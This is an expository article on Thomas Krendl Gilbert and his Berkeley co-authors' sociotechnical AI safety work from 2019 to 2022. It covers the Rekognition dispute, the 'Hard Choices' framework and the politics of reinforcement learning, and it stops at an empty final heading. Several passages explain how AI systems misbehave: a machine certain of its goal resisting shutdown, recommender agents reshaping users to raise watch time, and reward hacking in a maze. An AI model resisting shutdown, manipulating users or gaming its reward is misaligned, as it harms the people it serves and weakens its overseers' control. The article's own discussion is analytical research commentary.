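# Thomas Krendl Gilbert and sociotechnical AI safety work at Berkeley, 2019–2022

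## Gilbert, his Berkeley collaborators and the AI safety debate they joined

Thomas Krendl Gilbert is a researcher who works on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2019 and 2022, first at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at Cornell Tech in New York, Gilbert and a small group of co-authors, most of them engineers, argued that mathematics alone cannot settle whether an AI system is safe, because somebody first has to decide what the system ought to do. The people affected disagree about that, so the decision is political, and the group wanted engineers to treat it that way. They made this argument both to researchers worried about machines escaping human control and to researchers worried about discrimination by systems already in use, two communities that rarely talked to each other.

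### Career and collaborators

Before studying machine learning, Gilbert earned an M.Phil. in Political Thought and Intellectual History from Cambridge, according to Emerj's author page *Tom Gilbert*. At Berkeley he designed an interdisciplinary Ph.D. in Machine Ethics and Epistemology. A Federation of American Scientists profile from those years describes his research on how learning algorithms reopen old questions of democratic theory, in particular whether popular sovereignty can resolve ambiguous norms, with automated vehicles as the main application. Most of his later papers develop ideas already outlined in that profile.

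Gilbert wrote much of this work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley to study how AI can remain beneficial to people. CHAI also helped fund the research behind the 2022 white paper by Gilbert's group. So the criticism of CHAI's approach came from inside CHAI, which seems to have been comfortable with it. The center publicised the group's main philosophical paper in *Tom Gilbert Article to Appear in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and published a summary of the white paper in *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022).

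In May 2021 CHAI (2021) announced Gilbert's doctorate and a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, where Gilbert planned to expand the research community Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems. Gilbert was also the first Law & Society Fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. New America's profile *Thomas Krendl Gilbert* lists Gilbert as the current founder and chief executive of Hortus AI, which aims to help local communities adopt AI "on their own terms". Built In SF's *Hortus AI* dates the company to 2024 and describes its product, Trellis, as a consumer guide that matches AI tools to public-interest uses such as housing and health care.

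Gilbert's co-authors came from several disciplines. Roel Dobbe and Sarah Dean trained in Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department. Dobbe moved to the technology and policy faculty at Delft, and Dean, who works on control and optimisation, moved to Cornell. Yonatan Mintz is an industrial and systems engineer at Wisconsin-Madison. Nathan Lambert worked on robotics and machine learning at Berkeley, then joined the AI company Hugging Face. Tom Zick earned a Ph.D. at Berkeley and then went to Harvard Law School. Nitin Kohli was at Berkeley's School of Information, and McKane Andrus was at the non-profit Partnership on AI. Aaron Snoswell, who joined last, works on computational law in Queensland.

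Two other Berkeley organizations kept the group together. Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in Computing and Engineering (GEESE) was a graduate group, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) was a research center that funded part of the work and published the white paper. Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that a reading group with GEESE and CLTC had set out to produce such a paper.

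The main works, by the date of first release:

- July 2018: Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, a workshop paper with Gilbert and Kohli.
- November 2019: Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, on why "safety" stays vague until the people affected have argued it out.
- February 2021: Andrus, Dean and colleagues, *AI Development for the Public Interest*, on three research fields and the training of graduate students.
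- May 2021: Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, a comparison of the same three fields.
- June 2021: Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a rewritten version for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.
- February 2022: Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, the CLTC white paper on public policy for systems that learn by trial and error.
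- April 2022: Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, which develops the white paper's proposal for documenting such systems.

### From bias to feedback

The 2018 paper was written for fairness researchers, who mostly looked for prejudice that a model inherits from its training data. Dobbe and colleagues thought this too narrow and borrowed two further categories from the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. One of these, technical bias, enters when designers turn human matters into something a computer can handle. When Netflix replaced five-star ratings with "likes", for example, it changed how the system represents a viewer, and so what the system recommends. Police records show arrests, which are a poor measure of crimes committed. Choosing whether to reduce false alarms or missed cases is also a value judgment that data can't settle.

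Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use. Suppose a police department sends patrols wherever past records show the most crime. The patrols find more crime there, the new records justify more patrols, and the loop can continue whatever the true crime rate is. Dobbe, Dean, Gilbert and Kohli concluded that a system which acts on society and then learns from the response is better described as reinforcement learning, even if its designers only meant to make predictions. Their short position paper has no experiments, and the evidence for the policing loop comes from other researchers. But the group continued to treat feedback as the source of the problem in everything they wrote afterwards.

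### The two camps of 2019

A year later Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz widened the audience to include the researchers who worry about existential risk, meaning irreparable harm to civilisation as a whole. That community had concentrated on value alignment, the project of building AI systems that learn and act on what people want. CHAI's version rests on three principles that Russell set out in the book *Human Compatible* (2019):

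1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second principle matters most because it gives a machine a reason to accept being switched off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. If it is unsure what people want, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misjudged them, and allow it.

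The other camp studied fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that score borrowers or advise judges on whom to detain before trial. It had produced many statistical definitions of fairness and found that some of them conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score generally cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also produce false alarms at the same rate in both, so someone has to choose between these definitions.

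By the time Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz made their case, researchers in both AI safety and fairness had begun to concede that formal methods have limits. The three cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who wrote in 2018 that designers will unavoidably misstate some of what they want and that outside institutions must fill the gap. On fairness, they cite Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who had catalogued the ways mathematical abstraction leaves out the social setting.

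The remaining dispute was over the nature of the gap. In the 2021 version, Dobbe and colleagues object that value alignment assumes there is already a precise description of human preferences for a machine to discover. If people have not yet agreed how a system should behave, no such description exists, and better inference will not produce one.

*Human Compatible* has a chapter on conflicts between people, and Russell leans towards weighing everyone's preferences together, so the charge that alignment researchers forgot about disagreement is unfair to him. A narrower criticism is fair, because adding up preferences is itself one contested way of settling a dispute, and an engineer who builds it in has already taken a position on who counts and for how much.

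### What "sociotechnical" meant

The group called the alternative "sociotechnical". A sociotechnical approach treats a system as made up of its technology and the people, organisations and rules around it. An airliner is a clear example, because assessing its safety requires looking at flight-deck procedures and air traffic control as well as the aircraft.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz acknowledged that the idea was decades old. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that technical artefacts embody political arrangements, from which the three infer that the people affected should have a continuing say in the artefacts' design. Philip Agre, an AI researcher turned critic of the field, called in 1997 for a "critical technical practice", in which engineers question the metaphors and assumptions behind their own methods. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in aerospace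 and similar industries, treats safety as a property that emerges from the interaction of a system's parts, including people, and not from any one component alone.

In 2021 the group used this lens to compare AI safety and fairness with a third field, "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their label for work on robots and other physical systems that must operate around people. Andrus and colleagues argue that each field formed around one feared outcome (extinction for AI safety, inequity for fairness, accidents for robotics) and that its researchers keep refining mathematical tools to address that fear without examining the fear itself. They propose training graduate students as medical and law schools do, in clinics where students work with real clients under supervision, but they leave the design of such clinics to future work.

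Dean and colleagues claim that the fields differ less in their stated values than in their habits of abstraction. They compare the fields on four axes: what a field counts as valuable, how its models relate to the world, how it reaches agreement, and how it handles failure. Self-driving cars illustrate the second axis. An AI safety researcher might model the whole road and design incentives that align every driver's behavior. A robotics researcher takes the physics of moving vehicles as given and computes which collisions are reachable from the current position. A fairness researcher would collect data on crashes and ask who bears responsibility.

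The authors describe the three fields as well-read insiders, without a survey, and admit that their picture of robotics is "more speculative" than the other two. The comparison is still useful because it shows that all three fields decide early what to leave out of the model and seldom discuss that decision.

### Reinforcement learning, by way of a video app

That decision is unusually explicit in reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app, and another follows whenever the user swipes to skip or watches to the end.

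The learning system, called an *agent*, picks the next video. This choice is its *action*, and it is based on an *observation*, the record of videos watched and skipped. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which in the simplest version is the time the user spent watching. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on observations.

An engineer could write a policy by hand that shows each user recent videos on the topic they most often watch to the end. But the user may tire of that topic, and the engineer would never learn what else they might like. With RL, the engineer specifies only the general form of the policy (a function from viewing history to next video) and the reward. The algorithm then recommends videos, records the watch time and adjusts the policy. It sometimes repeats what has worked before (exploitation) and sometimes tries something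 new (exploration).

The goal is a high total reward over a run of decisions. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues write the total as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\dots+\gamma^{H}r_H$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the *horizon*, how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is above 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, rewards count for less the further they are in the future.

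A made-up example shows how much depends on these two settings. Suppose a user watches a lurid video for 60 seconds, but it makes them less interested in what follows, so they watch the next two videos for 20 and 10 seconds. If the first video is plainer, they watch all three for 40 seconds each.

| What the system counts | Lurid clip first | Plain clip first |
|---|---|---|
| First video only | 60 | 40 |
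| Three videos, γ = 0.3 | 66.9 | 55.6 |
| Three videos, γ = 0.9 | 86.1 | 108.4 |

The user and the videos are the same in every row. Only the designer's settings differ, and they determine which clip the system learns to show. The viewing data cannot establish which row is right, or whether watch time is the right reward in the first place. The white paper makes a similar point about Twitter, whose users presumably do not go there to maximise their time on the site. A policy can be optimal for the task the designer specified and still fail the people who use it.

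RL also usually assumes that the current *state*, the description of the situation at a given moment, and the current action are enough to predict what comes next, without earlier history. This standard model is called a Markov decision process. It is only an approximation for the video app, because a viewing record leaves out a bad day at work and everything the user does after closing the app.

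Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, trains a system to predict labels accurately. For example, the system might use a video's length, content and popularity to estimate how long somebody will watch it. An RL agent is instead trained to increase watch time, and its own recommendations determine which reactions it learns from. Because rewards add up over time, an agent with a long enough horizon can earn more reward by changing the user, for instance by cultivating a taste for whatever keeps people watching.

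The boundary between supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) is not entirely sharp. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues point out that supervised learning can count as a special case of RL in which the reward is accuracy and the horizon is a single decision. Contextual bandits, which are common in online advertising, fall between the two. They explore and collect rewards but do not model how a choice now will change the user later, so they cannot plan to manipulate a user over time.

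At the time of the white paper, most commercial recommenders were not RL systems in the strict sense. Its appendix attributes this to the huge number of videos to choose from, the difficulty of modelling human behaviour, and the size of the models, which companies could retrain at most once a day. Engineers instead combined predictive models with hand-written rules and revised both as results came in. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL" because the company's staff do the work of the learning algorithm. The analogy captures the feedback loop but obscures the fact, acknowledged in the appendix, that people overseeing such a system can notice when it is optimizing the wrong metric. The label soon applied literally to chatbots, and by their March 2023 revision the group could point to language models that developers fine-tune with RL on human feedback.

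## The facial recognition dispute and "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence"

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a facial recognition service sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to photos of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong settings. Dobbe and colleagues built the 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* around this dispute. Neither side denied the false matches, but they disagreed about whether the software was safe.

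### The test and Amazon's reply

Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, described how the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition software. The organisation built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with a public photo of every member of the House and Senate, at a cost of $12.33. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the customer can change. The ACLU used Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent.

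People of color made up 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches (11 of 28, by IFSEC Global's count). On those figures, the software falsely matched about one in ten members of color and one in 25 other members. The software may have been worse at telling darker faces apart, or the arrest photos may have contained more people of color, giving it more chances to mismatch members of color. Amazon raised the second possibility, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, and the test can't rule it out.

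Amazon's main defense was to dispute the confidence threshold used in the experiment. Singer (2018), in *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says*, reported that the company recommended 95 percent to police, although its website used 80 percent in an example about matching employees to their ID badges. A day later Amazon recommended 99 percent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). GeekWire reported that Amazon also repeated the experiment at 99 percent with 850,000 faces and got no false matches. In response, the ACLU (2018) pointed to a June 2017 post in which Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, explained how to search arrest photos with the threshold set at 85 percent.

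These results are all compatible. A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more real ones, and a count of false matches doesn't include those misses. The error rate also depends on whether one counts members or comparisons. The software falsely matched one in 19 members, but searching 25,000 photos for 535 people takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so it falsely matched only one member per 478,000 comparisons.

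Dobbe and colleagues get part of this story wrong. They write that the ACLU used the arrest photos "to train" Rekognition, but Snow describes only a database and a search, as does Wood, who ran AI at AWS. This matters for blame because a customer who trains a model may introduce the bias, and here the model was Amazon's. They also write that the test used Rekognition for something it was not explicitly meant to do, but the 2017 post had included instructions for using it to search arrest photos.

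### Safe for whom?

The 2019 version divides safety into protection from harm, robustness in adverse conditions and resiliency under stress. Dobbe and colleagues argue that all these terms are ambiguous until someone specifies whose safety is at stake.

Amazon treated protection as a matter between itself and its customers, and considered the software safe if it performed as intended at the recommended settings. The ACLU held that protection was owed to anyone whose face the police might search, including people who had never heard of Rekognition, since an apology after a wrongful stop comes too late to protect them.

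Disagreements about robustness are about who has to adapt. Engineers can refine the tool until a city can rely on it, or the city can change its police procedures to allow for the tool's errors. Amazon stressed that officers review the matches, which puts much of the burden on the police. The ACLU put the burden on Amazon, which had chosen the default and did not ask customers what they were using the software for.

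Resiliency is harder because it requires some idea of the healthy state a system should return to after a fault. Dobbe and colleagues think the dispute never reached this level, so they cite people outside it, including Luke Stark, who has compared facial recognition to plutonium and considers it so dangerous that governments should hardly ever allow it. On that view, facial recognition has no healthy state. But the ACLU had already said something similar in its first reply to Amazon, warning that changing the threshold "doesn't change the danger" and could make it worse. Presumably it meant that software that identifies people reliably is also better at tracking protesters.

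### Vagueness and the limits of each remedy

Dobbe and colleagues hold that "safe" is vague in the way that "heap" is vague. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Philosophers have several explanations for this, which the three authors classify using a scheme from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The 2021 version pairs each explanation with a kind of feedback that AI researchers or their critics favor. The last column shows how the pairing applies to Rekognition.

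| View of vagueness | Why the boundary is unclear | Favored feedback | Applied to Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | A sharp boundary exists, but people do not know where | Preference learning: infer what people want from their behavior | Infer the right threshold from how people respond to errors |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world fixes one boundary, and human values share no common scale | Refusal: reject the system | Stop selling face searches to police |
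| Semantic indeterminism | Each community sets the boundary by how it uses the word | Equitable outcomes: compare results across groups | Make false matches equally rare for every group |

None of these remedies is enough alone. Preference learning relies on observed behavior, but someone wrongly flagged by a search may never find out, and so may not react in a way the system could learn from. Watching people more closely would supply that data but increase surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system but provides no design for a better one. A system with equal error rates could still track every group's protests equally well.

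The practical point is convincing, but the pairing with theories of vagueness is loose. Someone can believe that "heap" has a hidden sharp boundary and still want to ban police face searches. The authors also seem unsure which theory fits whom. Both versions quote Mark Zuckerberg's hunch that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about, but the 2019 version uses it to illustrate semantic indeterminism and the 2021 version uses it to illustrate epistemicism. The second placement is surely right, but the change suggests that the authors used the philosophy to label positions they had already identified by other means.

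A distinction introduced in 2021 separates *normative uncertainty*, which is ignorance of a standard that a system could in principle learn, from *normative indeterminacy*, which is the absence of any agreed standard. The 2018 dispute suggests that the police, Amazon and the public had no shared view of which face searches were acceptable, so there was none for an engineer to discover.

### Parity and dissent

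Dobbe and colleagues borrow Chang's idea of parity to address what people should do when no agreed standard exists. Suppose someone is choosing between a teaching job and a research job and, after long thought, finds neither better. If the jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for teaching would make teaching the better choice. Most people find that the raise doesn't settle the choice, so the jobs were not equal to begin with.

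This reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument, does not establish parity on its own, because the chooser may not know which job is better, or the jobs may not be comparable. Chang rejects the second possibility. She argues that a dreadful teaching job would clearly be worse than the research job, and that it is hard to see how improving it little by little could make the two impossible to compare. She concludes that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. Such options are "on a par", and choosing between them is a hard choice. The chooser resolves it by committing to one option, and that commitment creates a new reason for choosing it.

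The example in the 2019 version obscures this. Dobbe and colleagues describe someone who wants to lose weight choosing between a banana and a donut. The banana is better for that aim, so the choice isn't hard.

For decisions that affect many people, Dobbe and colleagues add dissent, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson treats democratic decisions as experiments. People in different positions notice different failures, and if they cannot object, the majority will not learn that its policy is going wrong. Dissent therefore improves decisions as well as restraining the powerful. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the agreement behind a system's specification. The specification is the designer's definition of what the system observes, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. A police department that raises the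 threshold from 80 to 99 is giving ordinary feedback, whereas the ACLU is dissenting when it demands that police stop using the software, a demand that no setting can meet.

### From three stages to a cycle

In 2019 the authors went through design, training and deployment in order. By 2021 they had added an opening practice, renamed the other three and arranged all four in a cycle, so that a problem found in use can reopen the original question of what the system is for. They now described this in terms from cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to feedback. Each practice carries a dilemma for the people who build, use or are affected by a system. The journal version leaves out the Rekognition case, and the framework is much harder to judge without an example.

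**Sociotechnical specification** comes first. In this practice, the parties settle whom the system serves and who gets a say. Its dilemma is *inclusion or resolution*, because involving more people makes agreement more legitimate but harder to reach. The ACLU was the missing party in the Rekognition case, and its timeline says the Washington County sheriff's office warned Amazon in February 2017 that the ACLU might object to their work together. Dobbe and colleagues suggest settling in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to work out. That rule fails here because the parties disagree about what success is. Amazon thought the software worked well enough to ship with an 80 percent confidence threshold, while the ACLU thought it was dangerous at that setting.

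**Featurization** is the choice of what the system can represent. An *underfeaturized* model omits something people may want it to consider, while a *misfeaturized* one includes something in a way that harms people or shuts out their objections. Rekognition's default threshold did not depend on the purpose of a search, so it was the same for a badge check and a criminal investigation. Adding the purpose would help. Adding race to correct unequal errors might also help, but it would give the police a tool that sorts faces by race.

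**Optimization** covers how developers tune the system and decide that it is good enough. The dilemma is *verification or validation*. Engineers usually explain verification as checking that they built the system right, and validation as checking that they built the right system. Dobbe and colleagues swap these explanations in 2019, and again in their 2021 preprint and the published article. Their fuller descriptions are mostly conventional, with verification as a check against the specification and validation as a check in actual use, but they put users' needs under verification.

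Under the usual definitions, Amazon's rerun at 99 percent was closer to verification because it tested the software at the recommended setting. The ACLU's test was closer to validation because it resembled what the sheriff's office was doing, but it left out the officer who would look at the match before acting on it. In a sociotechnical approach, the system to test is the software and the officer together, and neither side tested that combination.

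**Integration** concerns how people live with the finished system. *Exit* means being able to leave, and *voice* means being able to change the system by speaking up. An AWS customer can exit by switching to a competitor, but a person whose arrest photo is in a police database cannot. "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" suggests that vulnerable groups could opt out of publicly operated facial recognition, which is hard to reconcile with criminal investigation, where suspects would opt out first. People in the database are therefore left with voice. By the summer of 2018 Amazon had heard from nearly 70 organisations, 19 investor groups, its own employees and more than 150,000 petitioners, but it continued to sell the software to police.

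### Does parity carry over to groups?

Chang's theory is about one person who is torn between options. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending it to many stakeholders, and say that this makes hard choices political. The extension raises a problem, because two parties can disagree bitterly without either facing options on a par. The ACLU thought a moratorium clearly better than police use at any threshold, and Amazon thought the reverse.

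Chang's remedy is also hard to apply here. A person can give herself a reason to teach by committing to it, but a police department that commits to face searches does not give the people it searches a reason to accept them. The political conclusion therefore depends more on Anderson than on Chang. People affected by a system need a way to object whether or not the options are on a par, and the paper could argue this directly with little loss.

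### Can an uncertain machine answer the critique?

Parity makes trouble for the simplest version of CHAI's plan, in which a machine stays uncertain about human preferences and keeps learning. Suppose a machine has two candidate reward functions, $u_1$ for catching suspects and $u_2$ for avoiding wrongful stops, and gives probability $p$ to the first being what people want. It ranks each option $x$ by expected reward:

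$$p\,u_1(x)+(1-p)\,u_2(x)$$

Suppose a loose threshold scores 8 on $u_1$ and 4 on $u_2$, while a strict threshold scores 4 and 8. If each function has a probability of $p=0.5$ of being the true one, both thresholds have an expected score of 6. Raising the strict threshold's score on $u_1$ to 4.2 raises its expected score to 6.1, so the machine chooses it. But a small improvement cannot decide between options that are on a par. More data would only change $p$, and if the standard is indeterminate, neither function is the true one.

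An engineer can avoid this by keeping the scores separate and ranking one option above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The improved strict threshold then ranks above the old strict threshold but remains unranked against the loose one, as parity requires. Mathematics can therefore represent a hard choice, but it still can't determine what to do next. The engineer could have the machine refer the choice to a human, but the police chief and the wrongly matched congressman would give different answers.

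Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a more institutional answer, based on the theory of incomplete contracting. Courts and social norms fill the gaps in contracts, so they suggest building machines that can draw on the same outside sources when a reward function doesn't cover a situation. Dobbe and colleagues object that the proposal still assumes there are norms for a machine to learn. This isn't enough to dismiss the proposal in general, since courts and customs do settle many gaps. But it is a fair objection to relying on the proposal for Rekognition, because American cities only began to ban municipal facial recognition in 2019 and the relevant norms were still disputed.

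### Who decides when dissent persists?

Economists who study incomplete contracts would answer this question by saying that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract doesn't specify. That is roughly what happened. Amazon set the default and raised its recommendation to police twice in two days. In June 2020, amid nationwide protests against police violence, it paused police sales for a year. It extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021).

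The pause continues in the May 2026 AWS service terms, which bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. Other clauses require law enforcement agencies that use it in investigations to disclose this publicly, and to have a trained person independently examine the evidence before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties. They set no minimum threshold. Critics got much of what they wanted, but Amazon made the decision and could reverse it.

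The restriction on police also does not cover other state users. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarises leaked documents about an upload in early 2024. If the report is right, millions of people had no exit and no voice. The documents do not establish what thresholds or human review the military used, and AWS said it could not see customers' workloads.

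Dobbe and colleagues offer little help with such cases. They write that if no consensus emerges, the option of not building the system "should be preserved", but they do not say who may exercise it. Giving every dissenter a veto would favor the existing arrangement, which also harms people, and letting the developer decide would make dissent advisory. In the 2021 preprint, they called for democratic procedures with "the teeth" to respond to hazards. In the published version, they called instead for oversight and dissent that support "machine politics", a vaguer phrase for deliberation among parties with power over a hard choice. Anderson's view suggests a better rule than either version gives, in which a legitimate majority decides and dissenters keep the means to reopen the decision.

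Two philosophers have applied parity to AI without addressing this problem. Bryce Goodman argued in 2021 that parity sets a strict limit on automation, since people should not hand their hard choices to machines. Chang's own proposal, from 2025, is more open to automation, with systems that recognise when options are on a par and leave the commitment to a human. Both approaches are easier to apply than the Dobbe framework because they assume a single chooser. That seems right for a patient choosing between treatments, but in a police search the human in the loop is an officer, and someone else has the most to lose.

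Dobbe later turned from parity towards system safety, Leveson's field. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe drew on the field's experience with software failures, and in 2025 criticised the International AI Safety Report for framing safety in mainly technical terms. Developers applying the method to Rekognition would name a hazard, such as an officer acting on a false match, then impose a constraint, such as independent confirmation, and make a particular organisation responsible for enforcing it. But the analysis starts from a list of losses that the stakeholders consider unacceptable. Amazon could have put wrongful arrests on that list and carried on selling to police with a 99 percent confidence threshold. The ACLU would also have listed the loss of anonymity at a protest, which a more accurate system makes worse.

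## Self-driving fleets, video feeds and power grids: the politics of reinforcement learning

The designer of a reinforcement learning (RL) system makes choices such as what earns reward and how far ahead the system plans, and the system then learns its own behavior. These choices are harder to inspect than the threshold that started the dispute over Rekognition, which any customer could see and change. In the white paper of February 2022, Gilbert and colleagues argue that when an RL system runs part of a public domain, its designer's choices decide how that domain will work. For example, somebody has to define good traffic before a fleet of cars can learn to drive well, and that definition is a matter of public policy. The group therefore wanted public bodies involved before a system goes into use, instead of measuring the damage afterwards.

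### Three kinds of feedback

An ordinary thermostat uses *control feedback*, turning the furnace on or off in response to the temperature according to a fixed rule. A smart thermostat also uses *behavioral feedback*, which means it adjusts that rule based on how well it has held the temperature. For example, it might heat more aggressively in winter.

*Exo-feedback* is the changes a device causes in the world that its specification leaves out. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the group's summary of the white paper, uses a thermostat as an example. People in a warmer house dress differently and other appliances use more electricity, and both changes eventually affect the temperature the thermostat reads.

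Only behavioral feedback is distinctive of RL. Cruise control also has control feedback, and Gilbert and colleagues accept that any model that engineers keep retraining on new data can produce exo-feedback. They argue that RL still deserves special attention because its designers build trial and error into the system, which makes responsibility hard to assign. If someone watches a violent extremist video and the system learns to recommend more of them, it is unclear whether the viewer or the company trained it to do that.

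### Four design choices

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues pair each of four design choices with a risk. One choice is the *horizon*, or how far ahead a system plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon might brake hard just before every stop sign, making other drivers defensive. With too long a horizon, it might crawl along to save fuel or prepare for a busy intersection miles ahead. The group calls the risk here *inappropriate flow*, meaning that information passes between people or organisations that should not share it. They take the idea from Nissenbaum's work on privacy, in which she judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Both driving examples describe bad driving rather than misplaced information, although planning further ahead does require data about more of people's lives. The group left a fuller analysis to future work.

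The choice of *rewards* creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the white paper's example, an agent in a maze receives a reward equal to minus its squared distance to the goal, and it learns to go around the maze instead of through it.

An invented example shows how this reward interacts with the horizon. A robot stands at distance 2 from its goal, on the wrong side of a wall. At each step $t$ its reward is

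$$r_t=-d_t^{2}$$

where $d_t$ is its distance from the goal. Waiting at the wall scores −4 a step. Walking round takes the robot further away before it gets closer, with distances of 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, then 0 from there on.

| Steps counted | Total for waiting | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −12 | −27 |
| 7 | −28 | −29 |
| 8 | −32 | −29 |
| 10 | −40 | −29 |

The best policy is to stand at the wall if the horizon is seven steps or fewer, and to walk around it if the horizon is longer. The detour is right for a delivery robot, but a similar detour counts as a hack in the white paper's maze, where the designer wanted the agent to find a way through. The reward function is the same in both cases. Designers can remove parts of a more complicated reward one at a time and watch what changes, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that several definitions may pass such a test, each specifying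 a different task.

Designers also *prune information* to simplify learning. Training a car to keep a fixed distance from everyone is much easier than training it to read pedestrians' eyes for signs that they are about to cross. This risks *regulatory capture*, which usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. Gilbert and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which one fleet dominates the roads, whatever its sensors can read becomes the working standard, and agencies start redesigning signs and crossings to suit those sensors.

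Finally, designers may *train multiple agents* in the same environment. The risk here is *Goodhart's law*: a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Clicks were a fair guide to what readers valued until publishers learned to write clickbait. Agents trained together can learn to anticipate each other, which helps, but they may also react to each other faster than any regulator can intervene. The group wants designers to show in advance that losses would stay contained, but admits that current theory is not enough to produce the documentation this would require.

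### Are roads being privatized?

Self-driving fleets are the white paper's strongest example. At a four-way stop, people use eye contact, hand gestures, horns and shared knowledge of the signs to work out who goes next. A designer could train a car to consider only its distance from other vehicles. A few such cars would be a nuisance, but if one company's cars filled the city, pedestrians and cyclists would have to adapt to them. Gilbert and colleagues write that in that case "roads are being privatized".

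Some people in the industry favored this kind of adaptation. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, argued in 2018 against building cars that could cope with somebody on a pogo stick. He preferred that the government "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

Gilbert had already written about the economics. CHAI's *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021) announced his essay on the subject that February, and a chapter of his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021), also covers it. In that chapter he challenges the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Gilbert accepts this for tasks that people have already defined well, but doubts that driving is one of them.

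Suppose a self-driving car reaches its destinations on time but keeps running over plastic and glass in streets where homeless people live. The company could send it down cleaner streets, improve its vision or strengthen the chassis. It could also ask the city to clear the debris or move the people living there. The reward hypothesis can't determine which fix is right, because each depends on a different view of what the car is for.

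A company might reply that it can add congestion, pollution and road wear to the reward as penalties. Gilbert calls this "computational governance" and objects that it would replace the boycotts and zoning fights through which residents argue about what makes a good neighborhood. An economist could fairly answer that penalizing congestion is better than ignoring it. Gilbert's objection is strongest against letting the company set the penalties.

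Gilbert describes the resulting power as both monopoly and monopsony. As a monopoly, a dominant fleet would be the only seller of driving and could decide how much a rider's time is worth compared with damage to the road. If its cars all favored the same highways, they would wear potholes there that the public would pay to repair. As a monopsony, the company would be the only buyer of the labor of regulators, manufacturers and city departments, who would have to support its sensors. Gilbert gives jaywalking as a precedent. By the 1930s, American pedestrians had largely given up the streets and learned to see themselves as a problem for cars to avoid.

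The monopoly argument is better than the monopsony one. A city that repaints its crossings for a fleet isn't selling anything, so "monopsony" is a loose name for dependence. Gilbert also changed his account of their sources. In the dissertation, monopoly power comes from how a company shapes rewards and monopsony power from how it restricts information, but in the white paper both come from pruning. "Privatized" is also an overstatement, since the streets stay publicly owned and a city or state can restrict what runs on them.

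Gilbert's remedy is to treat a fleet above a certain geographic size as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone on fair terms. A public commission would limit the costs it imposes, and open data interfaces would let smaller services compete. By November 2022 he was also writing about benefits. In *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gilbert (2022) suggests that fleets could make road access fairer and help residents reach grocery stores, though even electric cars could raise emissions if smoother traffic let roads carry twice as many. He expected fleets would have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

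### Video feeds and power grids

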